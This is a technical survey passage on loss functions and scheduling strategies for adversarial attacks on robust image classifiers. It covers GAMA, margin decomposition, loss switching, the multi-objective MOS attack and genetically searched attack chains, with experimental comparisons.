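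Researchers usually score segmentation by mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class across the whole test set. Under this score, the most damaging attack on one image depends on the attacks chosen for the others. SEA therefore starts with the single best attack for every image, goes through the images in random order, switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall score, and stops when no switch helps. This usually takes five to ten rounds and almost no extra compute, since the attacks have already run. But SEA has no counterpart to Square, and Croce and colleagues warn that it could overestimate the robustness of a segmentation model that masks its gradients.

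## What is gained by changing the loss during a run?

An attack can change its loss partway through a run, so that the second loss continues from the image the first has already altered, whereas an attack ensemble restarts from the original image for each loss. On ordinary adversarially trained models, switching losses during a run lowers robust accuracy by about 0.4 to 2.7 points compared with the best single loss at the same number of steps. On a few models where the two parts of the margin loss conflict, it lowers robust accuracy by more than 20 points compared with plain PGD.

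### A term that fades out

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a temporary term to the margin loss. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

$$L = \max_{i \ne y} p_i(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \, \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of softmax probabilities for the original image and $p(x')$ the list for the altered one. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls by 2 at every step, so it reaches zero after 25 of the 100 steps. For the rest of the run, the attack maximises the margin between probabilities alone. It starts by moving every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$ at random. The step size is $2\epsilon$ at first, a tenth of that after step 60 and a hundredth after step 85.

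The method borrows from graduated optimisation, which begins with a smoother version of a hard problem and gradually restores the original. The gradient of the added term is

$$2\lambda \sum_i \big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big) \nabla p_i(x'),$$

so a class counts for more the further its probability has already moved. Suppose the model gives the original image a probability of 0.60 for the true class, 0.30 for class A and 0.10 for class B, and that after the first step these have become 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. The margin depends only on the true class and its strongest rival, so on its own it would push the image towards A. With $\lambda$ at about 50, the added term gives the three classes weights of −5, −2 and +7. Adding the margin's −1 and +1 makes −6, −1 and +7, and the attack heads for B, the class that has so far been easiest to raise.

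The added term rewards any change in the probabilities, including a change that helps the model. If the starting noise raises the true class's probability by more than one percentage point, the term at first pushes that probability up harder than the margin pushes it down. This may be why the schedule matters so much. Sriramanan and colleagues tried several schedules on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with the same squared term. Robust accuracy under the attack was 48.40% without the added term and 47.76% when the term's weight faded over 25 steps. When the weight faded over all 100 steps, robust accuracy was 50.64%, so the attack was weaker than without the term.

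They also added GAMA's ingredients one at a time in an attack on TRADES, with 100 steps and no restarts:

| Attack on TRADES | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.61 |
| Margin between logits instead | 54.19 |
| Margin between probabilities instead | 53.94 |
| With the fading term | 53.73 |
| With starting noise of ±ε as well (GAMA) | 53.29 |

The fading term accounts for only 0.21 of the 2.32 points, less than the starting noise and far less than switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss. The noise and the fading term may work together, though, because the term has no gradient at the original image, so the attack has to start away from that image for the term to have an effect.

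GAMA as a whole works well. On ten CIFAR-10 defences, a single run left robust accuracy 0.31 to 1.04 points lower than the best of PGD, FAB and the two untargeted versions of APGD. FAB came second on nine of the ten and took about six times as long as GAMA. At 500 steps per image, GAMA with five restarts was about even with Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack aimed at five wrong classes. GAMA did better on four models, MultiTargeted did better on five, and they tied on one. Using GAMA's loss in the five targeted runs beat both attacks on every model, by 0.08 to 0.35 points. This suggests that gradually shifting to the margin loss and targeting separate classes address partly different failures.

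A similar combination reached 53.01% on TRADES with 2,000 gradient steps per image, slightly below MultiTargeted's figure and with a ninetieth of the steps.

No schedule for changing the loss helps much when the gradients are misleading. On one MNIST model, GAMA left 87.27% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack left 79.02%. AutoAttack's advantage came mostly from Square Attack, which reached 79.66% by itself.

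### When half of the margin loss dominates

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of $\nabla z_{\max}$, which raises the strongest rival's logit, and $-\nabla z_y$, which lowers the true class's logit. In *Imbalanced gradients*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2023) study what happens when these point in opposite directions. The larger one then determines the direction of the step, even if only the smaller one leads to a misclassification.

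A made-up model with one input and two classes shows how. The attacker may change the input by any $\delta$ between −2 and 2. The rival class's logit is $1 - \delta$, and the true class's logit is $2 - 2\delta$, clipped to between 1 and 2.5.

| δ | True-class logit | Rival logit | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 (start) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
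| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

At the start, the rival term has a slope of −1 and the true-class term a slope of +2. They add up to +1, so PGD with small steps moves right and settles near $\delta = 0.5$, where the model is still correct. The model errs only below $\delta = -1.5$. An attack that raised only the rival's logit would move left to −2 and succeed.

The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack of Ma and colleagues therefore begins with one term alone. At step $k$ of restart $r$ it maximises

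$$\ell = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & k < K', \; r \text{ even} \\ -z_y & k < K', \; r \text{ odd} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & k \ge K', \end{cases}$$

with $K' = 20$ and 100 steps in total. The restarts alternate between the two terms because the evaluator doesn't know which one will lead to a mistake. In each stage the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and falls to zero along a cosine curve.

Label smoothing, a training method that rewards a model for spreading some probability evenly over the wrong classes, is one cause of the imbalance. It flattens the wrong-class logits, so their gradients shrink and the true-class term dominates. Ma and colleagues trained a network with heavy label smoothing and no adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 7.87% under PGD and 0.06% under MD. On three published defences that combine label smoothing with adversarial training, robust accuracy was 22 to 28 points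 lower under MD than under PGD. One of these is the Zhang and Xu model, on which Croce and Hein had found large differences between losses. Its robust accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under MD.

More restarts do not solve the problem. The first version of *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tests PGD on 1,000 images with 100 restarts of 400 steps each. The Zhang and Xu model still had 70.70% accuracy, so the misleading direction must extend over much of the region around each image.

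Part of MD's lead over PGD could come from its step size, since the PGD runs in the main comparison used fixed steps of a tenth of the budget. In the made-up example, a first step of $2\epsilon = 4$ would take PGD to the right-hand edge, and the next would take it to −2, where it succeeds without changing the loss. Ma and colleagues better isolated the effect of the loss in a test with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients using only forward passes. With the same number of iterations and queries, MD's sequence of losses raised the share of images that SPSA broke by 10.9 to 17.4 percentage points on three imbalanced models, which is good evidence that the loss itself matters.

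The gains over stronger attacks are smaller. On 11 of 24 models, MD brought robust accuracy more than one point below the best of the other untargeted attacks. The largest drop was from 43.79% to 39.39%. On the Zhang and Xu model, FAB did better than MD, at 43.96%, and AutoAttack reached 36.46%.

When Ma and colleagues gave each wrong class its own run, most of MD's advantage disappeared. Robust accuracy under targeted MD was within 0.06 points of that under the best other targeted attack on 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 models, and 0.27 to 1.33 points lower on the other four. Trying several targets evidently avoids much of the imbalance even if the loss stays the same throughout the run. Ma and colleagues also replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with MD and its targeted version. This lowered robust accuracy on 15 of the 20 models, by at most 0.40 points, but one of the attacks they removed was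 Square, which protects the ensemble against useless gradients.

An evaluator could try to spot the problem in advance with the gradient imbalance ratio that Ma and colleagues propose. It uses only the pixels where the two terms push in opposite directions. The size of the margin gradient is summed over the pixels where the first term is stronger, then over those where the second is stronger, and the larger total is divided by the smaller. The ratio is high on several of the models whose robustness PGD overestimates, but it doesn't predict how much an attack will gain. The defence MART has a higher ratio than JARN-AT1, yet MD improved on the best other untargeted attack by 0.30 points on MART and 2.04 points on JARN-AT1. The ratio is measured before the attack begins and can fall within a few steps.

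### Switching between complete losses

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use the three standard losses as they are. They divide a run of $T$ steps into $K$ equal stages and maximise a different loss in each:

$$\ell_t = \mathcal{L}_k \quad \text{for} \quad \frac{(k-1)T}{K} \le t < \frac{kT}{K}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

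Each stage starts from the final image of the previous stage. With two stages and 100 steps, for example, the attack might maximize cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and the margin loss for the next 50.

Their main experiment covers 25 adversarially trained models: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Every attack had 100 steps of a fixed size, $\epsilon/4$, and started from the original image without noise or restarts. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because only the loss differs. Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss and then DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the best single loss on all 25 models:

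| Test set | Models | Average reduction (points) | Range (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.09 | 0.47–2.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.43–1.48 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 2.11 | 1.66–2.68 |

The comparison is demanding because an evaluator would have to try all three losses to know which is best for a given model. Two stages did about as well as three. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy followed by DLR left the same average robust accuracy as the three-stage attack, 55.76%. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gave no meaningful gain over the better single loss, with differences between −0.06 and +0.04 points on every model. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two formulas.

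On the CIFAR-10 models, the three-stage attack also beat all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks in their untargeted form when each attack ran for 100 steps. It reduced the models' robust accuracy to 0.11 to 1.08 points below what the best of those attacks achieved, although it used neither momentum nor an adaptive step size.

Antoniou and colleagues then compared switching with two other ways of using cross-entropy and the margin loss together. One maximises a fixed weighted sum for the whole run, the crudest form of joint maximisation. The other is a small ensemble of two separate PGD runs, with 50 steps on each loss. These are the averages over the 15 CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps in total for every attack:

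| Use of the two losses | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47 |
| Margin only | 56.95 |
| Whichever of the two is better on each model | 56.85 |
| Weighted sums, 25% of one and 75% of the other | 57.09 and 56.87 |
| Margin, then cross-entropy | 56.20 |
| Separate runs | 56.08 |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80 |

On average, the weighted sums did not beat the better single loss. Separate runs with each loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.77 points compared with the better single loss, and switching from cross-entropy to the margin lowered it by 1.05. So nearly three quarters of the benefit comes from using both losses. The rest, 0.28 points on average, comes from continuing with the altered image instead of starting again. This gain is small but consistent, between 0.11 and 0.46 points on each of the 15 models.

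### Does switching make the search more varied?

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching losses works because it makes the attack visit more varied points. They measured how far the image moves at each step, averaged over 100 images, on three models. With a single loss, the distance shrinks during the run, even though the nominal step size is fixed, and the search becomes local. In the runs with several losses, the distance jumps when the loss changes.

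The jump is real, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. Under the $\ell_\infty$ update, a pixel at the edge of the budget stays there as long as the gradient pushes it outwards. Changing the loss changes the gradient, so some of these pixels move back inwards and the image moves further, whether or not the new region contains more mistakes.

The order of the losses is a better test of whether variety is the main cause. Going from the margin loss to cross-entropy is as much of a switch as going the other way, so if it were, both orders should beat separate runs. The reverse order did worse than separate runs on all 15 models. Extra variety from random restarts also helps little. With a decaying step size, five noisy restarts of the three-stage attack used five times the computation of one run from the original image and lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.10 points more.

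PGD can fall into cycles, returning to points it has already visited, and Croce and Hein credited some of APGD's strength to avoiding them. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that APGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse. If so, escaping a cycle may not help much by itself.

A more likely explanation is that the two losses suit different parts of the run. The gradient of cross-entropy takes every class into account, which helps while the image is far from being misclassified. The margin loss works better near the end because it is always higher when the image is misclassified than when it is classified correctly. Cross-entropy can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one, so a second stage that maximises it may undo a successful attack.

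The other methods follow the same order. GAMA starts with a term that involves all the classes and finishes with the margin alone. The best version of Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack also goes from cross-entropy to a margin. When Ma and colleagues reversed MD's two stages on the Zhang and Xu model, robust accuracy rose from 45.07% to 47.08%.

Antoniou and colleagues also suggest that GAMA and MD may succeed because they switch losses, whatever their designers intended. The results on the 15 CIFAR-10 models are compatible with this, because GAMA, MD and the three-stage attack have rather different first stages but reach almost the same average robust accuracy. With matching step-size schedules and no restarts, the three-stage attack left robust accuracy an average of 0.13 points lower than GAMA did and 0.12 points lower than MD did. Its result differed from GAMA's by more than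 0.2 points on only one model, where it was 1.10 points lower.

However, the suggestion doesn't hold for the badly imbalanced models. None of the four that Ma and colleagues focused on is among the 15. On one of them, the Zhang and Xu model, MD without its second stage reached 45.72%, only 0.65 points above the complete attack and far below PGD's 73.05%. Nearly all of MD's gain over PGD on this model came from maximising single terms, before any switch to the full margin.

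There seems to be little work from 2025 or 2026 on scheduling loss weights within an attack on a classifier. One example is *DARD* (2025), whose attack first concentrates on images that the model classifies correctly, then gradually shifts weight to misclassified ones to keep them misclassified. The attack supplies training images for a student network that learns from a teacher, so it is meant to build a defence rather than evaluate one. In an evaluation, such a weight would have no effect on PGD with an ordinary loss, because it only rescales each image's gradient and PGD uses only the gradient's signs.

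## Can one run maximise several losses at once?

Joint maximisation uses all the losses at every step instead of switching between them. Its simplest form is a fixed weighted sum, but when Antoniou and colleagues tried this, it did no better on average than the better single loss. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the weights at every step so that the loss with the lowest value counts most. With eight losses, this multi-objective set-based (MOS) attack left almost the same robust accuracy as eight separate runs, in fewer gradient steps. But most of its strength seems to come from the particular losses it uses rather than from maximising them together.

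### What a weighted sum can miss

Let $L_i(\delta)$ be the value of loss $i$ after the attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$ to the image. Usually no single $\delta$ maximises all $m$ losses, so Guo and colleagues look for good compromises. A perturbation is Pareto optimal if no other perturbation within the budget makes every loss at least as high and at least one loss higher.

Suppose the budget allows four perturbations:

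| Perturbation | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A, B and C are Pareto optimal, but D is not, because C is higher on both losses. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted sum is $1 + 2w$ for A, $3 - 2w$ for B and 1.8 for C. Either A or B always scores at least 2, so no choice of weights selects C. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe this as a general weakness of weighted sums, which miss every solution on a non-convex part of the Pareto front (the set of loss values that Pareto-optimal solutions reach). Maximising the lower of the two losses does select C.

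C may still be no better than A as an attack. The evaluator wants a misclassified image, and high values on several losses matter only if they help produce one. Since a perfect optimiser would need only the margin loss, any benefit of adding other losses must come from making the optimisation easier.

### Weights that follow the lowest loss

The rule that picks C is a case of the Chebyshev form (also spelled Tchebycheff). Turned round for losses that the attacker wants to raise, the standard version is

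$$\min_{\delta} \max_i \; w_i \big(z_i^* - L_i(\delta)\big),$$

where $z_i^*$ is an ideal value slightly above the highest that loss $i$ can reach. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall. Guo and colleagues write $\max_\delta \min_i w_i |L_i(\delta) - z_i^*|$ instead, which would reward moving away from the ideal if $z_i^*$ really were the ideal value. The slip doesn't affect their final formula, where they set every $z_i^*$ to zero, make the weights equal and drop the absolute value. What remains is $\max_\delta \min_i L_i(\delta)$, which is equivalent to the standard form with the same ideal value for every loss.

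The plain minimum has a practical problem. Its gradient is the gradient of whichever loss is lowest, so when two losses are nearly level, the attack can jump back and forth between them. Guo and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation. For a single perturbation it is

$$g(\delta) = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^m e^{-L_i(\delta)/\mu},$$

where the smoothing parameter $\mu$ is positive. This value is never above the true minimum and never more than $\mu \log m$ below it. By the chain rule,

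$$\nabla g = -\mu \, \frac{\sum_i e^{-L_i/\mu} \, (-\nabla L_i/\mu)}{\sum_j e^{-L_j/\mu}} = \sum_i w_i \nabla L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-L_i/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j/\mu}}.$$

Each step follows a weighted average of the loss gradients, and each gradient's weight falls exponentially as its loss rises. With losses of 2.0 and 0.5 and $\mu = 1$, the two exponentials are 0.135 and 0.607, which gives weights of 0.18 and 0.82. With $\mu = 0.1$, the lower loss gets nearly all the weight, and with $\mu = 10$ the weights are 0.46 and 0.54, close to a plain average.

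The extra losses add very little computation. They all depend on the same logits, so the attack can combine their gradients there and then make one backward pass through the network. Older multi-objective methods such as the multiple gradient descent algorithm need a separate gradient for every loss, and at each step they also solve a small optimisation problem to find a direction that improves all the losses.

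### When the losses have different scales

A loss with a low value gets a larger weight on the assumption that it has been maximised less than the others, but its values may be low simply because of how it is defined. Adding 3 to the second loss in the example would not change its gradient or where it reaches its maximum. The losses would then be 2.0 and 3.5, and the weights would swap to 0.82 and 0.18.

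Cross-entropy and the margin loss show the same problem. The margin equals cross-entropy plus $\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability. That logarithm is negative, so the margin is always lower and the plain minimum of the two is just the margin loss. With $\mu = 1$, the smoothed version gives cross-entropy a weight of

$$w_{\mathrm{CE}} = \frac{p_{\max}}{1 + p_{\max}}.$$

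This is about 0.05 when $p_{\max}$ is 0.05 and about 0.31 when it is 0.45. So cross-entropy typically has the least influence on confidently classified images and more near the decision boundary. In the experiments on switching losses, the opposite order worked better.

The scale of the logits matters too, because a joint objective that also contains cross-entropy and the margin loses the scale invariance of Croce and Hein's DLR. The table takes the earlier three-class example, in which all the models make the same decisions, and computes the weights for $\mu = 1$:

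| Logits | CE, margin and DLR losses | CE weight | Margin weight | DLR weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.05, 0) | 0.92, −0.25, −0.83 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| (3, 0.5, 0) | 0.12, −2.5, −0.83 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| (30, 5, 0) | 0.00, −25, −0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the joint attack has become an attack on the margin loss alone.

Guo and colleagues' pool contains cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a boosted cross-entropy that also penalises a high $p_{\max}$, and four formulas generated by a search program. As printed, one of those four exceeds 22,000 on every image, so without rescaling it would have no weight for any ordinary $\mu$.

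For objectives on different scales, Lin and colleagues recommend converting each one to

$$\hat L_i = \frac{L_i - L_{i,\min}}{L_{i,\max} - L_{i,\min}}$$

with known or predicted limits. An attacker doesn't know these limits in advance, but could estimate them from a short trial run on each loss. Guo and colleagues describe no such step during the attack and give no value for $\mu$, although they call the method parameter-free. The value can matter. On five engineering design problems, Lin and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 1, and no single value was best on all five. The largest did worse on one problem than the unsmoothed form.

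### Several perturbations at once

The full MOS attack maintains a set $\Delta$ of $K$ perturbations of the same image. It gives each loss credit for its highest value anywhere in the set, then tries to raise the lowest of these values:

$$\max_{\Delta} \min_i \max_k L_i(\delta_k), \qquad g(\Delta) = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^m \Big( \sum_{k=1}^K e^{L_i(\delta_k)/\mu} \Big)^{-1}.$$

The formula on the right is the smoothed version, which reduces to the earlier formula when $K = 1$. Guo and colleagues maximise the smoothed version with APGD, projecting each perturbation into the budget separately.

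Writing $A_i$ for the inner sum over $k$, the gradient for one perturbation is

$$\nabla_{\delta_k} g = \sum_i \frac{A_i^{-1}}{\sum_j A_j^{-1}} \cdot \frac{e^{L_i(\delta_k)/\mu}}{A_i} \, \nabla L_i(\delta_k).$$

The first factor favours losses that are low across the whole set, and the second favours losses that are already higher for this perturbation than for the others. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and one perturbation has losses of 2.0 and 0.5, while another has 1.0 and 1.5. If the first perturbation were optimised alone, its second loss would get 82% of the weight. In the pair, that loss gets only 38% because the other perturbation already has a higher value for it, so the perturbations tend to specialise in different losses.

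*Few for Many* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of covering many objectives with a small set of solutions, such as five for more than 100 objectives. With as many solutions as objectives, each solution can handle one objective, and the ideal result matches that of separate runs. In tests with five solutions and 128 random convex objectives to minimise, smoothing lowered the worst objective value from an average of 0.49 to 0.19. Lin and colleagues also prove that when all the weights are positive, every solution in a set that is optimal under the smoothed form is Pareto optimal. The unsmoothed form doesn't guarantee this for every solution, because a solution that doesn't affect the worst objective can be poor without changing the score.

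These methods suit problems where every objective matters, such as an attack that must fool even the hardest of several models with the same image. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports a test on four MNIST models under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, in which adjusting the weights during the run raised the share of images that fooled all four from 48.17% with equal weights to 90.16%. When evaluating a single classifier, an attack only needs the image to be misclassified, even if seven of the eight losses stay low.

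### Tests on 17 models

Guo and colleagues tested the attack with all eight losses, MOS-8, on 12 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and five ImageNet models at 4/255, all from RobustBench. They compared it with APGD on cross-entropy and with eight separate APGD runs, one per loss. Every run had 50 steps. Averaging their results over the models gives:

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (%) | ImageNet robust accuracy (%) |
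| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE, one run | 50 | 64.17 | 34.22 |
| APGD-CE, five restarts | 250 | 64.00 | 34.06 |
| MOS-8, one perturbation | 50 | 61.67 | 31.54 |
| MOS-8, five perturbations | 250 | 61.44 | 31.28 |
| Eight separate runs | 400 | 61.46 | 31.22 |

With five perturbations, MOS-8 beat five restarts of APGD-CE on every model, by 1.85 to 3.51 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 to 3.78 on ImageNet. (These differences are calculated from the success rates, because several of the differences Guo and colleagues print do not match those rates.) However, cross-entropy is a weak baseline, because the margin loss alone usually beats it on adversarially trained models.

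Comparing MOS-8 with the eight separate runs is a better test, and the gap there almost disappears. With five perturbations, MOS-8 left lower robust accuracy than the separate runs on eight of the 12 CIFAR-10 models and two of the five ImageNet models. The differences ranged from 0.10 points in favour of MOS-8 to 0.03 against it on CIFAR-10, and from 0.14 in favour to 0.20 against on ImageNet. Average ranks among the tested attacks exaggerate these differences. For CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues give average ranks of 1.58 for MOS-8 and 2.00 for the separate runs in their text, but the figures in their table work out at 1.33 and 1.75. On ImageNet the separate runs ranked better, at 1.40 against 1.60 for MOS-8.

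MOS-8 used 250 gradient steps per image and the separate runs used 400. An evaluator could close most of that gap by skipping images that an earlier run has already broken, as AutoAttack does. On the CIFAR-10 models, if the cross-entropy run went first, this would bring the separate runs down to about 270 steps per image on average.

The strength of this baseline is also unclear. Guo and colleagues describe it as an ensemble that collects the best outcomes, which suggests that an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. But they also list one best loss for each model, so the figure could be the result for that loss alone. If so, a single run with the right loss would match five jointly optimised perturbations, though the evaluator would still have to find that loss.

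A third comparison was with ACG, a variant of APGD that uses conjugate gradients, run with the margin loss and five restarts of 100 steps. In the table, MOS-8 with one perturbation and a tenth of the steps beat ACG on all 17 models. In the text, however, ACG has the best result on three CIFAR-10 models, so MOS-8's advantage here is less certain.

### How far do the losses conflict?

On CIFAR-10, going from one perturbation to five lowered average robust accuracy by 0.23 points, and going from five to eight lowered it by only another 0.01. Five restarts of plain cross-entropy alone lowered it by 0.17 points compared with one run. Extra perturbations would help much more if the losses required very different perturbations, because a single one would then have to sacrifice some of the losses.

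Guo and colleagues also ran APGD five times on each of the eight losses and counted an image as broken if any of the 40 runs succeeded. Robust accuracy was 0.27 to 0.76 points lower than under MOS-8 with one perturbation, and 0.08 to 0.34 points lower than under MOS-8 with eight. They call this result an upper bound on the attack's success, but it is only an estimate, because a joint run could break an image that all 40 miss.

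To measure the overlap between losses directly, they examined the sets of eight perturbations. They first converted each loss to a scale from 0 to 1, written $\bar L_i$, and looked for a small subset that keeps the high values. A selection variable $\beta_k$ between 0 and 1 marks how strongly to keep perturbation $k$. Apart from some smoothing, the method minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \Big( \max_k \bar L_i(\delta_k) - \max_k \beta_k \bar L_i(\delta_k) \Big) + \lambda \sum_k \beta_k, \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

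and keeps the perturbations whose $\beta_k$ passes 0.85. A perturbation that survives counts as serving a loss if it exceeds 75% of the highest value in the set. The list of losses it serves is its pattern.

On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of these perturbations served all eight losses, and on ImageNet 57.8% did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the losses conflict little. The percentages probably exaggerate the agreement, for three reasons:

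- The perturbations come from an attack that was trying to raise all eight losses. Maximising each loss separately and then measuring the others would be a harder test.
- The selection favours perturbations that serve many losses. Keeping one costs 1 under the formula, and a perturbation that is best on a single loss can recover at most 1.
- Two losses can agree up to 75% of their highest values and still disagree about the rest, which may decide whether the image crosses the boundary.

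The most common of the remaining patterns grouped cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, boosted cross-entropy and two of the program-written losses. The next most common grouped the other two program-written losses. This order was the same on both data sets, and the patterns were similar across network architectures, except for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Since cross-entropy and the margin loss are in the same group, the benefit of switching between them probably has more to do with the path the attack takes than with where each loss is highest.

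Guo and colleagues used the patterns to build a smaller attack, MOS-3\*, with three program-written losses, two from the larger group and one from the smaller. For comparison, MOS-3 uses cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. They tested both on three large CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network:

| Robust accuracy (%) | Steps | Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | Salman and colleagues (2020), ImageNet |
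| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | 50 | 68.57 | 68.11 | 69.55 | 40.98 |
| MOS-3, one perturbation | 50 | 68.81 | 68.37 | 69.77 | 41.18 |
| MOS-8, one perturbation | 50 | 66.67 | 66.28 | 67.21 | 39.24 |
| MOS-3\*, one perturbation | 50 | 66.49 | 66.09 | 66.97 | 39.14 |
| MOS-3\*, three perturbations | 150 | 66.40 | 66.07 | 66.93 | 38.92 |
| Eight separate runs | 400 | 66.50 | 66.06 | 66.94 | 38.74 |

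MOS-3\* is the most useful result for an evaluator with little computing time. With one perturbation and 50 steps, it came within 0.03 points of the eight separate runs on the three CIFAR-10 networks and was 0.40 points behind them on the ImageNet network. It also beat MOS-8 with one perturbation on all four networks, by 0.10 to 0.24 points, so a single perturbation is slightly less effective when it has to maximise five more losses.

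The MOS-3 row is the clearest evidence on joint maximisation itself. With the same number of steps, a single run maximising the three standard losses together did slightly worse than cross-entropy alone on all four models. The joint objective apparently lost the advantage of including the margin loss. Poorly matched loss scales could explain this even if the losses hardly conflict.

Replacing those three losses with the three in MOS-3\* lowered robust accuracy by 2.04 to 2.80 points, far more than any change in the number of perturbations did. This doesn't show that the patterns are a good guide to choosing losses, because MOS-3\* includes the best of the eight losses for each of these four models, and Guo and colleagues did not test other trios with the same mix of groups.

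## What does search over chains of attacks find?

Switching between losses and maximising them jointly both require a person to pick the losses. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a genetic algorithm to pick whole attacks, each with its own loss, and link them in a chain. On seven CIFAR-10 models, the best chain left robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.68 points lower than AutoAttack did. Much of the chain's strength comes from one component, Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack. Later tests suggest that chaining attacks saves time but hardly changes the result.

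### From an ensemble to a chain

Each attack in a chain starts from the output of the one before, so $N$ attacks produce a series of images from the original image $x$:

$$x_1 = A_1(x; \epsilon_1, t_1), \quad x_2 = A_2(x_1; \epsilon_2, t_2), \quad \dots, \quad x_N = A_N(x_{N-1}; \epsilon_N, t_N).$$

Here $A_i$ is the attack in position $i$, $t_i$ is its number of steps, and $\epsilon_i$ is its magnitude, the maximum change it may make to its starting image. Mao and colleagues reason that the first attack can bring the image close to the decision boundary, where the next attack is more likely to succeed. Antoniou and colleagues' switching runs are chains in which every attack is PGD and only the loss changes.

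The changes made by successive attacks in a chain add up. If the budget is 8/255 and one attack brightens a pixel by 8 steps and the next by 4 more, the pixel ends up 12 steps from its original value. Mao and colleagues therefore re-project the image between attacks, which here clips the change from 12 steps to 8. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, they can scale down the whole change instead, so a change of length 0.75 under a budget of 0.5 shrinks to two thirds of its length. Clipping may turn a misclassified image back into a correctly classified one, so the evaluator has to check the model's prediction after clipping.

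With re-projection, a chain searches the same set of images as a single attack, $B(x,\epsilon)$. Without a common budget, it searches a larger set, which makes some of the most striking results hard to interpret. In Mao and colleagues' opening example, a one-step gradient attack applied after a rotation-and-shift attack reached a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. But neither attack alone could produce an image that is both rotated and perturbed.

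They also tested chains on a contest data set of birds and bicycles, where the attacker has no pixel budget. Two leading defences classified nearly every image correctly under each base attack, but almost none after chains such as fog, more fog and then a gradient-free attack. These defences clearly fail on combined changes, but this test, too, gives little evidence about whether chains search better within a fixed budget.

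### How the genetic search works

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, each position in the chain has seven options:

- FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes a single gradient step
- PGD on cross-entropy
- PGD on cross-entropy with momentum
- PGD on the margin loss
- MultiTargeted, with nine target classes
- SPSA, which estimates gradients from forward passes
- an identity operation, which does nothing and so allows shorter chains

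Each of the seven operations has eight possible magnitudes and eight possible step counts, which makes $7 \times 8 \times 8 = 448$ settings per position and $448^3$, or about 90 million, chains of length three. Many of these are duplicates because the identity operation ignores both settings and FGSM always takes one step, so at most 36 million are distinct.

The search looks for a chain $s$ that breaks many images with few gradient steps. Its objective, to be minimised, is

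$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[f(s(x)) \text{ is wrong}\big] + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^N t_i.$$

The CIFAR-10 search used 4,000 training images and $\alpha = 0.001$. If the first term is a count of images, as printed, a thousand extra steps count only as much as one unbroken image, so the second term mostly settles ties. The printed formula also counts MultiTargeted's steps only once, although the attack repeats them for all nine targets, which would bias the search towards it.

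NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm, works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random chains.
2. Run each chain on the search images and record how well and how cheaply it attacks.
3. Pick parents by tournament, in which a few chains compete and the best one wins.
4. Make ten new chains. Crossover cuts two parents and joins the start of one to the end of the other, and mutation changes some settings at random.
5. Pool the old and new chains and keep the best 20.
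6. After 40 generations, return the chain with the lowest objective.

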